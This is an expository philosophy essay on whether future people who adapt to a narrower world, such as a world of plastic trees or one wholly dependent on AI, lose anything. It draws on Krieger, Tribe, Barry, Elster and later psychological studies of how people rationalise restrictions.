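# Adaptive preferences and whether future people are harmed by losing options they never miss

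## What is the objection, and where does it come from?

An adaptive preference is one shaped by limited options, so that a person wants only what they can have. A villager who never had the chance to go to school and doesn't want to may have one, and so may a prisoner who has come to like his cell. Philosophers and economists are interested in such preferences because many of them judge how well a person's life is going by whether they get what they want. Wants that shrink to fit circumstances make that test unreliable, since someone may then get everything they want and still have very little.

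The difficulty is greater with people who do not exist yet. Each generation forms its wants in the world the previous one left behind. Suppose that world now offers fewer options, because a forest has gone or a country can no longer run its hospitals without artificial intelligence (AI). The people who grow up there may be content. Anyone who regrets what they lack then faces the objection that they have lost nothing, because they get what they want and do not want what is missing.

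An option is something a person could do, be or have if they chose it, and an option set is all the options open to a person or a generation. One world is narrower than another if its option set lacks options that the other's contained. A narrower world may still be richer and healthier. A preference is a ranking of options, which need not be within reach. Someone who lives a day's journey from any wood can still prefer a walk in the woods to a walk down a shopping street. Preferences adapt when such rankings drift towards the options available. Adapted successors are later people whose preferences fit the narrower world they inherit. An unmissed loss is the absence of an option that earlier people had and that those now without it do not want or know of. Here "loss" means only that the option has gone, since whether anyone is worse off without it is in dispute.

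### The argument step by step

In full, the objection runs as follows.

1. How well off people are depends only on how far they get what they themselves prefer.
2. People's preferences adapt to what is available to them.
3. So people who grow up in a narrower world can come to prefer what it offers, and can get what they prefer as fully as people in a wider world do.
4. So they can be just as well off as people in the wider world.
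5. People have lost something only if they are worse off without it. Successors who have adapted in this way are no worse off, so they have lost nothing.

Step 1 is subjective welfarism, the view that only people's satisfaction, judged by their own preferences, counts towards how well off they are. The political theorist Edward Page (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice of What*, similarly describes welfarism as the view that welfare, which depends on whether a person's desires come true, is the only value to take seriously for its own sake. Some legal theorists use "subjective welfarism" for a related doctrine about government. According to the summary in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies it to the idea that a democratic state should base its decisions solely on private preferences, an idea he rejects. The objection depends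 on the claim about well-being, which a person could reject while accepting the doctrine about government. They might want governments to defer to citizens because officials are poor judges, and still think that citizens sometimes want things that do them no good.

That claim is appealing because it lets people judge their own lives. A critic who calls contented people badly off overrules their judgment, which looks worse when the critic belongs to an earlier generation with its own tastes. A similar view has respectable backing in economics. The philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed (2016), in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, cites the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1991 that the present owes the future "a general capacity to create well-being, not any particular thing". On Solow's principle, a generation may use up a forest if it leaves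 its successors able to satisfy themselves by other means. Page concludes that a welfarist can argue for preserving a natural resource only by appealing to the human desires it serves.

Step 2 is a factual claim, and Page gives a plausible version of it. People born into a changed climate might learn to care less about clean air and mild weather, or learn to like what a warmer and wetter climate allows. Page calls such people contented victims, and observes that anyone who measures equality by welfare would see no injustice between them and the generation that changed the climate. Some wants may be harder to change. Zwarthoed mentions the biophilia hypothesis, which holds that humans have evolved an instinctive attraction to living things. If that is right, a taste for real trees would be hard to unlearn. But the evidence Zwarthoed reviews gives rather more support to the opposite idea, that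 nature triggers inborn fears, and it also suggests that culture and education do much to shape how much people like natural surroundings.

Invented numbers help to show how the argument treats two sets of preferences. Suppose that in a wide world, physicians and officials work with AI but could still diagnose a patient or draw up a budget without it. In the narrow world that follows, nobody can, though hospitals still cure people and pensions still arrive on time. Each population rates both worlds on a scale from 0 to 10.

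| | Rating of the wide world | Rating of the narrow world |
|---|---|---|
| People who grew up in the wide world | 8 | 4 |
| People who grew up in the narrow world | 6 | 8 |

Whoever presses the objection compares 8 with 8, each population's rating of its own world, and finds no difference. The 4 and the 6 drop out. They are worth a look, though. By the preferences of the older population, the change costs four points. By the preferences of the younger one it is a gain of two, perhaps because they find the thought of a human surgeon alarming and the work of governing tedious. Each group ranks its own world first. A critic who says that the successors are four points down has measured their lives with their ancestors' preferences, which is just what a subjective welfarist will not allow. (The comparison of 8 with 8 has a weakness of its own, since it takes for granted that both groups use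 the scale alike. People who know only the narrow world might mean by 8 that they can think of nothing more to ask for.)

A natural reply is that nobody knows what later people will want, so it seems prudent to leave them many options and raise the odds that something will suit them. Zwarthoed points out that this reasoning treats future preferences as if they would form independently of what people inherit. If preferences form in response to the inheritance, people left with a single option might still be satisfied, and there would be no need to leave more options as a precaution.

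### Three routes to not wanting

A population can come to lack a desire in quite different ways, and we can't tell from the 8 in the bottom row of the table which of them occurred.

Someone may give up a thing they wanted. For example, a physician may learn to diagnose by eye and ear, then see her hospital switch entirely to AI. She minds for some years and then stops minding. Judged by her own preferences, her welfare starts at 8, drops to 4 when the hospital switches, and returns to 8 as her preferences change. Even a subjective welfarist must therefore count a loss, though a temporary one. She can also compare the two arrangements and could say whether she changed her mind or merely stopped hoping.

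Her granddaughter never knew the old arrangement, and has a constant rating of 8. The objection fits the granddaughter best because nobody took anything from her, so any complaint on her behalf has to rest on what she might have had.

Now suppose that a ministry of education foresees that children who long to be doctors or legislators will grow up frustrated, so it designs a curriculum that keeps them from ever forming the wish. Its pupils also rate their world at 8. But the ministry chose which row of the table they would belong to, and it chose the narrow world because that was more convenient to supply. If the pupils' contentment is enough to show that they have lost nothing, a generation could excuse using up anything by first making sure that its heirs would not mind.

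Page draws a similar distinction. Social, educational and cultural policies help to form each generation's desires, but people may also adapt to a decaying environment whatever their predecessors intended. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who wrote the standard account of adaptive preferences, used the term more narrowly still, for wants that shrink without the person choosing it. A general statement of the objection covers the physician, the granddaughter and the pupils alike, so a reader can easily accept it with the granddaughter in mind and then find that they have accepted it for the pupils too.

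### The plastic trees of Los Angeles

The dispute over contented successors began with a road median in Los Angeles County. In the early 1970s, the building of a box culvert, a concrete channel for water, left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median of a major boulevard there. Living trees could not grow in so little soil, so county officials decided to install more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs, as the law professor Laurence Tribe recounts in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). The plants had factory-made leaves and branches on a frame of plumbing pipes, with a coat of plastic, and they stood in concrete planters full of rock and epoxy. Vandals tore down a number of them, and the county halted further planting.

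In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?*, a 1973 article in *Science*, the environmental policy writer Martin Krieger argued that very little was wrong with them. He thought people learn to want rare environments. They had learned to prize wilderness partly through advertising, and they could learn to enjoy plentiful substitutes the same way. Public authorities could therefore steer people towards wanting the environments "likely to be available at low cost". Krieger compared this with art, where he thought it was snobbery to insist on an original if a forgery gives the same experience apart from the viewer's knowledge that it is a forgery.

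Krieger's proposal goes further than the objection requires. A person can hold that successors who happen to adapt have lost nothing without recommending that anyone deliberately adapt them. Krieger did recommend deliberate adaptation, at least as a policy worth considering, because of cost, so his successors are like the ministry's pupils rather than the granddaughter.

Krieger left room for reservations. He offered his conclusion as a "guess", and he wrote that society was increasingly receptive to "responsible interventions" in how people experience nature, which implies that some interventions would be irresponsible. Satisfaction alone cannot distinguish the two, since a successful intervention of either kind leaves people satisfied. Cost was also not his only concern. Sagoff (1974), in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, cites an earlier paper in which Krieger argued that federal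 environmental policy made the rich richer and the poor poorer. Sagoff's explanation is that the rich have the leisure to acquire a taste for beautiful places and the money to live near them. Given this concern about inequality, proposing a good imitation within everyone's reach is less cynical than it sounds.

Zwarthoed notes that readers have taken Krieger's article in two ways. Some think he started from the premise that satisfying preferences is what matters and simply followed it to its conclusion. Others read the article as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a premise by deriving something absurd from it. Sagoff, then a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, treated it as the second and replied with deadpan satire. He praised L. D. Beachene of Oklahoma City, who had spent $7,000 on artificial turf and shrubs and had the only lawn that stayed green in a drought. By the same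 reasoning, Sagoff wrote, the country should cut down Sequoia National Park, plant soybeans there, and put up plastic redwoods near Disneyland, where more tourists could enjoy them.

Sagoff also rejected one defence of real trees, that they are more beautiful than plastic ones. Philosophers have usually defined beauty by the pleasure it gives, so this defence still appeals to satisfaction, and a skilful copy with cleaner lines and clearer colours may please more than its original. Sagoff concluded that the fault lay in step 1. He argued that pleasure cannot justify an activity, because whether the pleasure is justified depends on the activity itself. His examples, the enjoyment of flattery and of public hangings, show that a pleasure can count against the person who has it. But they are poor comparisons for a family happily picnicking under a plastic oak, because the family degrades nobody.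 A reductio also persuades only readers who already find its conclusion absurd, and this one doesn't explain to anyone else why plastic trees are wrong.

Tribe thought the real limit of cost-benefit analysis was its assumption that the satisfaction of individual wants is the only defensible measure of the good. Anyone who accepts that assumption must also accept that the inquiry is over if analysts can find no want that real trees would serve better than plastic ones after suitable "education". Critics often made a different complaint, that the method left out "fragile" values such as natural beauty because these have no market price. Tribe thought this complaint misplaced. In his view, analysts can put a figure on almost anything, as they did when they turned the swimming and boating on a cleaner Delaware River into dollars. Where the figures are dubious, they can describe the value in words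 and work out what it would cost to respect it.

The quotation marks around "education" are Tribe's, and they matter to his argument because the wants that settle the question are the ones people will have after the policy has shaped them. Tribe held that the great environmental choices of his time would not only serve a nation's existing values but also change the experiences open to people, and so change their preferences. He compared a planner who ignores this to a marksman firing at a moving target attached to his own arm. In the table's terms, choosing between the wide world and the narrow one also determines which row of preferences will be there to judge the choice. Ratings from people who grew up in the chosen world therefore cannot be independent evidence that the choice was right.

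In place of wants, Tribe first suggested that people have obligations to nature and that the law might recognise rights in natural objects. If so, plastic trees may be wrong even though no human being is worse off for them, but this does not answer the objection as it applies to people. Nor does it help with a society that has forgotten how to practise medicine, where nothing in nature has been wronged. Tribe also argued that free people do more than follow their wants. They decide which wants and values to have, and so what kind of people to become. This argument does apply to hospitals and governments. It also allowed him to ask whether we want our descendants to live in a plastic world and enjoy it, which makes their enjoyment part of what needs judging. But it is unclear who "we" includes. A generation that decides what its grandchildren will want uses its own freedom to settle much of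 what they could have decided for themselves, and Tribe's formula does not establish whose freedom should prevail.

### Barry's electronic birds

More than twenty years later, the British political philosopher Brian Barry used the plastic trees example in the theory of justice between generations. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997), he asked what sustainability is supposed to sustain. He argued that there must be some X whose value each generation should pass on undiminished, as far as it can. He first considered the ability to satisfy one's wants, but rejected it because people might learn to find satisfaction in wholly artificial landscapes, walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang above them. Even so, Barry was convinced that "something horrible would have happened" to people who could live this way and feel no lack of the living things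 these had replaced.

He also rejected the chance to live a good life as people now conceive it. Human beings form their own ideas of a good life, and he thought it presumptuous and unfair for one generation to pre-empt the choices of another. His own answer was that later people should have the opportunity to live well by their own conception. The two rejections show how hard it is to choose a standard for judging the narrow world. If we use its inhabitants' preferences, the comparison is 8 with 8, and no loss appears. The comparison becomes 8 with 4 only if we use the preferences of earlier people, who are now dead.

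Barry's picture is brief, and a reader could object to it for reasons unrelated to adaptation, such as that a world without plants might be poor or soon run short of air. Zwarthoed revises it to remove such reasons. In the Plastic Trees World, earlier generations have driven all plants and animals to extinction, possibly in pursuit of comfort for everyone, including their descendants. Those descendants live at least as well, materially, as the Western middle and upper classes do today, and they are as satisfied as anyone was before. They eat synthetic proteins, and artificial carbon sinks and soil stabilisers have replaced vegetation. They cannot bring the plants and animals back. The AI-dependent society in the table follows the same design. It is healthy and orderly, and its people are content but cannot reverse their dependence.

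Many readers still recoil under these stipulations, and their reaction needs an explanation. Barry reported a conviction and gave little argument for it, and his sentence has two possible meanings. He may have meant that it is horrible for people to have no trees. In that case they are worse off for a lack they do not feel, and step 1 is false. Or he may have meant that it is horrible for people to have become the sort who would not miss trees. In that case the fault lies in how their preferences came about, and the satisfaction of those preferences is weaker evidence of a good life than it seems. Similarly, a citizen of the AI-dependent society might be badly off because no human can treat her illness or govern her country, or because she has never thought to want one to.

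## What did Elster find wrong with wanting only what one can have?

If the horror in Barry's picture lies in how people came not to miss real trees, we need an account of what was wrong with that process. Elster had tried to give one fifteen years before Barry's essay. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1982) asked why the satisfaction of wants should determine what is just when those wants may result from the limits in dispute. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour. Utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, would find no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them. Anyone who cites his indifference as a reason for excluding him is using an effect of the exclusion to justify it.

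Elster thought the problem affected every theory that relies on people's wants, including that of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls measured justice by people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, but he still needed preferences to judge whether a bundle with more income was better than one with more liberty, and those preferences may have adapted too.

### How the grapes turn sour

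Elster's account begins with a person who wants something and can't get it. It is hard to go on wanting a great many things one cannot possibly have, and the strain calls for relief. Here Elster borrowed from the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose theory of cognitive dissonance describes how people reduce the discomfort of attitudes that clash. The person does not decide to want less. Something like a drive lowers the value they put on the object until the strain eases, and all they notice is that the object no longer appeals to them. In Elster's phrase, the change takes place "behind my back". (Psychologists have since looked for this kind of rationalisation in experiments, but Elster's moral argument requires only that it sometimes occurs.)

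Because people don't consciously direct this process, it tends to overshoot. They want less than they could have had, or, like the subjects of ancient rulers studied by the French historian Paul Veyne, they glorify their masters rather than merely putting up with them. The process also works mostly by lowering people's opinion of what they can't have. Elster imagines a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Either would ease his frustration, but only the first is what the fox does.

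### Other ways for a want to change

Much of Elster's essay distinguishes adaptive preference formation from processes that look like it, such as learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. His new preference should survive a return to the farm if he has learned what city life is like, but going back will probably revive his old preference if he has merely got used to the city. So Elster treats easy reversal as a sign of adaptation, though an imperfect one, since addictions are also hard to reverse and involve no learning. Utilitarians can account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. Habituation is harder for them to handle, because a labourer who prefers whichever place he lives in gives them no ranking to use.

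In precommitment, a person limits their own options to protect a preference they already have. For example, some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, a person forms the preference because their options are already limited.

Manipulation requires someone else who sets out to shape the person's wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes had called this the supreme exercise of power. Elster agreed that contented subjects suit their rulers, but he denied that this explains the contentment. Subjects adapt because they could not bear constant frustration, whatever its effect on their rulers. He also followed Veyne in doubting that rulers could produce such attitudes on purpose. But he condemned deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" as a violation of autonomy, by which he meant, roughly, a person's control over what they come to want. So he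 would have said that the ministry of education that keeps children from wishing to be doctors manipulates them, and he could have objected to its curriculum without any theory of sour grapes.

Some people want things because they cannot have them. Elster's example is a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Circumstances shape these wants too, but in the opposite direction from sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster found such wants less troubling for ethics because getting over them makes a person both more autonomous and more satisfied. Getting over sour grapes may make someone more autonomous but less happy, and a theory of justice then needs a way to decide which matters more.

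An employee who misses a promotion and says "my superiors fear my ability" has a false picture of what happened, which is wishful thinking. One who says the top job wasn't worth having has changed how much they value it, which is adaptation. The fable doesn't fit neatly into either category, because in La Fontaine's French version the fox calls the grapes too green, which is a mistake about the grapes. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), the philosopher Hugh Breakey argues that the fox is irrational only because of this mistake. Breakey thinks the fox would have acted sensibly if he had simply dropped a desire that was doing him no good.

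The employee might instead take up the cello, having noticed how much free time the lesser job leaves. Elster called this character planning, which means deliberately changing one's desires to fit what is possible, and he associated it with the Stoics and with Buddhism. The planner sees that they are frustrated, understands why, and acts on a desire to have different desires. Elster held that character planning can improve a person's welfare without reducing their autonomy. It can also leave them more satisfied than adaptation would, since it tends to raise the value of what they have, while adaptation lowers the value of what they lack. He therefore objected to people unknowingly adapting their desires to what they can have, not to their wanting only what they can have.

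### The contented slave

The same difficulty arises for freedom. If being free meant only that nothing frustrates one's desires, a slave could become free by ceasing to want whatever the master forbids. The master could even free him by conditioning him not to want those things. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, used this argument against defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants. As Elster reads him, Berlin concluded that freedom must include being able to do things one does not now want but might come to want.

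The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit later added to Berlin's point that a prisoner does not become free by learning to like the cell. Pettit argued that the prisoner does not become free by charming the warder into unlocking it either, since he still depends on the warder's good mood. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has the power to close their options at will.

Elster accepted Berlin's argument about the master but thought it treated the slave's case too hastily. A person's wants are not their own if other people have conditioned them or if they have shrunk without the person noticing. But Elster was willing to call a person free if they had trained their desires as the Stoics did. He defined a free man as one who is free to do everything he autonomously wants to do. It is hard to accept that a Stoic slave is free when his owner can still sell him. The training may have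 given him self-command, but it has not reduced his owner's power over him, so Pettit's argument applies to him in full.

The definition also requires a way of recognising an autonomous want, and Elster admitted that he had none. He proposed indirect tests, but they address only adaptation. If a person wants to do something and knows that they are free to do it and free not to do it, then necessity cannot have produced the want, though advertising or envy might have.

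Wanting many things one can't have is also evidence that a person isn't in the habit of adjusting their desires to what they can get. There is more reason to suspect such adjustment when the best thing a person can get is also the best thing they can imagine, especially if they have few options. But this match doesn't prove it, since a successful character planner would show the same match.

Elster's remaining test is that a change in the available options should not reverse a person's strict preferences. If someone strictly prefers x to y under one set of options, they should not strictly prefer y to x under another. Preferences may fade into indifference, since nobody needs fine distinctions among things out of reach, and indifference may sharpen into preference. But a fox who likes raspberries better than strawberries has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes.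 Elster also gives the example of a civilian who would rather be free than a prisoner in a camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would most like to be a guard, then a free civilian, and last a prisoner. A Stoic might have become indifferent between freedom and the camp, but no sensible exercise in self-mastery would make a guard's life the most attractive of the three.

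### Was the Industrial Revolution a mistake?

Elster applied his argument to the question of whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians had compared real wages, employment, sickness and death rates between 1750 and 1850. Elster pointed out that if welfare consists in satisfying wants, they also needed to know how people's wants had changed. Industrialization might have raised people's hopes faster than their incomes.

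Elster's model has three possible states of society: life before industry, industrial life as it turned out, and an industrial society whose benefits go further. The following numbers are invented, but they meet all his conditions.

| Average satisfaction | Life before industry | Industrial life as it was | Industry with greater benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the wants of people before industry | 8 | 5 | 6 |
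| By the wants of people after it | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The villagers live in the world they rate highest of the three. Their industrial descendants would not go back, since they rate the old life at 3. But they can now imagine a better life than their own, and their satisfaction, at 6, is lower than the villagers' was.

Utilitarians who use only rankings cannot say which world is better, because each population prefers its own. Those who add up satisfaction must compare 8 with 6 and conclude that the country should have stayed as it was. Elster rejected both results. He thought a theory of justice should guide choices in important cases, which ranking alone fails to do, and should not violate strong moral convictions, which adding up satisfaction does. The totals leave out the autonomy the industrial workers had gained, since their wants were no longer limited to what they could get. Elster thought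 a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Otherwise it would be hard to object to solving social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". He quoted Friedrich Engels, who had called pre-industrial life cosy and romantic but "not worthy of human beings".

The argument depends on why the workers were frustrated. *The American Soldier*, a study of troops in the Second World War, found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggested another explanation, that soldiers who saw people like themselves promoted stopped telling themselves they didn't want promotion. Utilitarians can set aside misery that rests on false hopes, so the case against utilitarianism is weaker if the industrial workers' misery was of that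 kind. Elster doubted that false hopes could account for all of it, but he conceded "a gap in my argument" and left readers to judge its size.

Critics found other gaps after Elster reworked the essay as a chapter of a 1983 book. The French economist Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, noted that the model has villagers rank a society they could not have imagined, and that Elster's tests give conflicting results for his main example. The workers want something beyond their reach, which is evidence of their autonomy. But the ranking of the old life and the new has reversed over time, which violates Elster's condition on rankings.

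In his 1983 review of the book for the London Review of Books, Barry asked who was supposed to be comparing what, since hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850. Someone living in 1850 might find an earlier man's life pretty tough, yet suppose that anyone who had grown up as that man would have found it all right. Barry saw no reason why that judgment should decide anything. He also questioned the arithmetic, since counting satisfied wants without subtracting unsatisfied ones may put a worker with many wants ahead of a villager with few, even though more of the worker's wants go unmet.

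Barry's deepest objection was to Elster's use of the word "irrational" for wants with the wrong kind of cause. Elster granted that every desire has causes. Most people stop wanting what they can't get and come to want what they can, and Barry asked why they shouldn't. People in 1850 cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people in 1750, and that change could have happened without anyone deceiving themselves. Barry thought such changes might simply be fortunate, and neither rational nor irrational.

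### Hidden causes and second thoughts

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn, a philosopher at Glasgow, took up the question Barry said Elster had left unanswered. Colburn agreed that adaptation damages autonomy but thought Elster's explanation was circular. Elster had defined autonomy in his book as whatever remains once we remove the wants that arose in bad ways, so he could not then say that those ways are bad because they damage autonomy.

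Elster also did not draw a firm line between adaptation and character planning. He called adaptation a purely causal process, but a planned change of character has causes as well. He stressed that adaptation is unconscious, but people also get hungry before lunch without consciously cultivating their appetite, and only a very strict idea of autonomy would treat that as a problem. Finally, he said that drives produce adaptation, while desires about desires produce planned change. Colburn counters with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants to have only obedient desires. That higher desire leads her, without her noticing, to suppress her wish not to wash the dishes. She seems less autonomous as a result, even though a desire about desires produced the change.

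Colburn's own explanation is that adaptation works by covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference and the person is necessarily unaware that it does. Someone who has never wondered why she likes cricket is not covertly influenced in this sense, because she could find out and go on liking it. The fox, however, could hardly go on thinking that the grapes are sour if he knew that he thought so only because they hang too high. If a preference depends on a person's not knowing where it came from, she has not decided on it for herself. The character planner, by contrast, knows what is changing her because she chose it. Colburn would not object even if she asked an expert in hidden persuasion to work on her, provided that she made the decision openly.

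Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. On his test, as Breakey reports it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, however they came by it and even if they have not yet examined it. Breakey supports this approach with the example of Amy, a tennis player whose parents forced her to practise relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune. Amy is now an adult and loves the game, so anyone who stopped her playing would do her real harm, whatever her parents did. The example shows that a preference can have worth despite a bad origin, but not that the origin was harmless. Colburn could accept everything Breakey concludes from it, because a preference can be worth respecting even if the person did not arrive at it autonomously.

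Breakey also doubts that most adaptation happens without people's awareness. People burn photographs of a former lover or tell themselves to grow up. This falls well short of Stoic discipline, but they have some idea of what they are doing, and Breakey sees no reason to deny that they are at least partly autonomous. If he is right, Elster's objection applies to fewer people than it seemed to, even among those who once had a desire and lost it.

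### People who never wanted the grapes

The fox wanted the grapes before he despised them. The physician whose hospital switched to AI also had a desire and then lost it, so Elster's theory fits her case well. We can ask whether she talked herself out of it, learned that the machines were better, or lost interest in what she could no longer do.

Her granddaughter has never wanted a human to diagnose her. Elster's mechanism does not apply to her, because without a frustrated desire she had no strain to relieve and nothing for a drive to downgrade. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum would also criticize this limitation. Elster's condition on rankings does not apply either, because the granddaughter has had only one ranking. It may be the reverse of her grandmother's, but two people can disagree without either having distorted her own desires. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character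 Planning*, argued that sour grapes leave a person with incoherent preferences and that character planning does not. The fox, for example, may still like sweet grapes in general while spurning this bunch. This distinction does not help with the granddaughter, whose preferences can be coherent because she has never cared for anything of the kind.

Some of Elster's tests can still be applied to her. One is whether she is free to do otherwise. She can't choose a human physician, so this test can't rule out that her preference for the machine is adaptive. It doesn't show that the preference is adaptive either, since she might have preferred the machine anyway. Her unfulfilled wants are weak evidence. If she longs to live to two hundred or to sing like her sister, that would show that she doesn't generally limit her desires to what she can have, but not why she has no desire for a human physician.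 The most informative test would be to make human physicians available again and see whether her preference lasted, which is possible only while someone can still train them. Nobody could run such a test in Zwarthoed's Plastic Trees World, where every living tree has gone for good.

Elster's main example, however, is closer to the granddaughter's case than to the fox's. He described the Industrial Revolution as a release from adaptive preferences. But the villagers of 1750 can hardly have longed for cheap factory cloth and railway travel, been refused them, and turned against them. Perhaps Elster supposed that they had stifled older hopes, of land or of better treatment. If so, the example fits his mechanism but has little bearing on people with no such history. If they had never had such hopes, he must have thought that wants confined to a narrow set of options lack autonomy even when nobody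 has felt frustrated. That broader claim applies to the granddaughter. In the table, moving back from industrial life to the village raises satisfaction from 6 to 8, but something of value is lost. But the broader claim can no longer rest on a process that works without a person's knowledge, and Barry's question about the poachers returns. What was available in childhood shapes everyone's wants, including those of people who grew up with a great many options.

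Colburn's criterion applies to only some successors. The granddaughter can learn that she prefers machines because she grew up with them and go on preferring them, much as people do on learning why they like their mother's cooking, so the explanation doesn't have to stay hidden. The case is different if she believes that human physicians were butchers, and believes it only because the thought makes her own position comfortable. In general, though, growing up in a narrower world is not a covert influence in Colburn's sense. He was writing about people who could not have known how their preferences formed or changed, whereas most contented successors could learn how theirs formed from a history book.

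Bruckner's test doesn't depend on how a preference was formed, so it applies to the granddaughter as easily as to anyone. How much we learn from it depends on what she must know when she reflects. If she needs only the information she already has, she will almost certainly endorse her preference, and so will nearly every contented successor. If she must first know what it is like to be in the care of a good human physician, she may have no way of taking the test. An intermediate version, in which she reads what her grandmother wrote and talks to people who disagree with her, seems fairer. She might still endorse her preference after that, and Bruckner's test would then give the defender of contented successors a better argument than satisfaction alone.

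Colburn's criterion and Bruckner's can disagree about the ministry's pupils. Suppose the ministry published the purpose of its curriculum. If the pupils then stopped being indifferent to medicine and government, their indifference had depended on concealment, and both philosophers would have grounds to object. A more thorough ministry would also teach its pupils to approve of being taught this way. They could then read the announcement and still endorse what they want on reflection, as Friedman's obedient wife might endorse washing the dishes. Nothing would be concealed, so Colburn could not object on that ground, and the pupils would pass Bruckner's test because the ministry had prepared them for it.

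## Do people really stop missing what they cannot have?

So far, step 2 of the objection, that preferences adapt to what is available, has rested on a fable and some plausible examples. Researchers have looked for adaptation in two main ways. Psychologists tell people they are likely to gain or lose something, or wait for a new law to take something away, and then ask how those people feel about it. Economists use panel surveys, which question the same people every year, to see whether life satisfaction recovers after a misfortune.

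The two methods measure different things. The physician whose hospital switched to AI might go back to rating her life at 8 because she has remarried and taken up gardening, but still wish she could diagnose patients herself. The objection is about people who no longer want what is missing, so a recovery in satisfaction is not enough to establish it.

### Warming to the inevitable

Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California in the week before the American presidential election of 2000 (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Each survey opened with one of five forecasts from a supposed panel of experts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated, on a nine-point scale, how desirable each man's presidency would be.

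Democrats and Republicans both tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast made him more likely to win. Republicans rated Gore higher if they read that he was ahead, and Democrats rated him lower if they read that he was behind. Democrats also rated Bush higher if they read that he was ahead, but this effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. People with no party showed no such pattern. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise only outcomes they care about, since someone who doesn't want a thing has no reason to disparage it. Two other psychologists had earlier found no rationalisation when they asked students about events such as higher ticket prices for sports matches, and Kay and colleagues suggested that those students hadn't cared enough.

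A forecast also shows which candidate is popular, so some people may have followed the crowd. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Some students read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or very small. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable the students found it, whether it was a rise or a cut, but the likelihood of a small change didn't affect how desirable they found it.

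People's preferences did not reverse in either study. Students always rated a cut in fees above a rise, and partisans on the whole still much preferred their own candidate. A student who finds a probable fee increase slightly less awful still wants lower fees, so the change Kay and colleagues observed was less complete than the fox's.

Their participants were reacting to predictions. The psychologist Kristin Laurin wanted to know what happens when a prediction comes true. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reported three field studies timed around real events. The first concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably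 than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked them to estimate how much of their smoking they did in those places, and later asked them again. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the law took effect gave much the same estimate as before. Those who answered just afterwards gave a lower one, as if they had never smoked there much.

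For the third study, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, a week before his inauguration, and within three days after it. Their attitudes were more favourable once he was in office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Whether they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him made no difference, so the shift is hard to attribute to new information.

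Of the three results, the one about smokers matters most for unmissed losses. The people in the other two liked a new situation a little better, but the smokers changed their account of what they had given up. If people commonly do this, they will understate what they lost when asked about a restriction, and their children will hear the same understated account. However, the result does not show that anyone stopped wanting to smoke on a patio. Surveys taken within days of an event also cannot show whether people's opinions keep softening for ten years or return to what they were by the summer.

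People can also do the opposite and want a thing more because someone is taking it away, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people who thought a restriction was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and valued the freedom they were losing less. When there was a small chance that the restriction would not take effect, people viewed it less favourably than the comparison group and valued the freedom more. These findings fit Elster's fox, who was sure he would never get the grapes. They also suggest that patients would miss human physicians more while a few hospitals still employed them than after the last one had retired.

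### Grapes that turn out to be sweet

Failure can put something out of reach, just as a law can. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent studied the effects of failure in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States (*Greener grass or sour grapes?*, 2020; described in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*). In most of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test, and the researchers randomly gave them good or poor feedback. Those given poor feedback expected less happiness from a top score on the real test than those given good feedback did.

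The researchers then gave everyone a top score. The people who had apparently failed the practice round were as happy with it as the others. They had been wrong about how much they would enjoy success, as Breakey's fox was wrong about the grapes.

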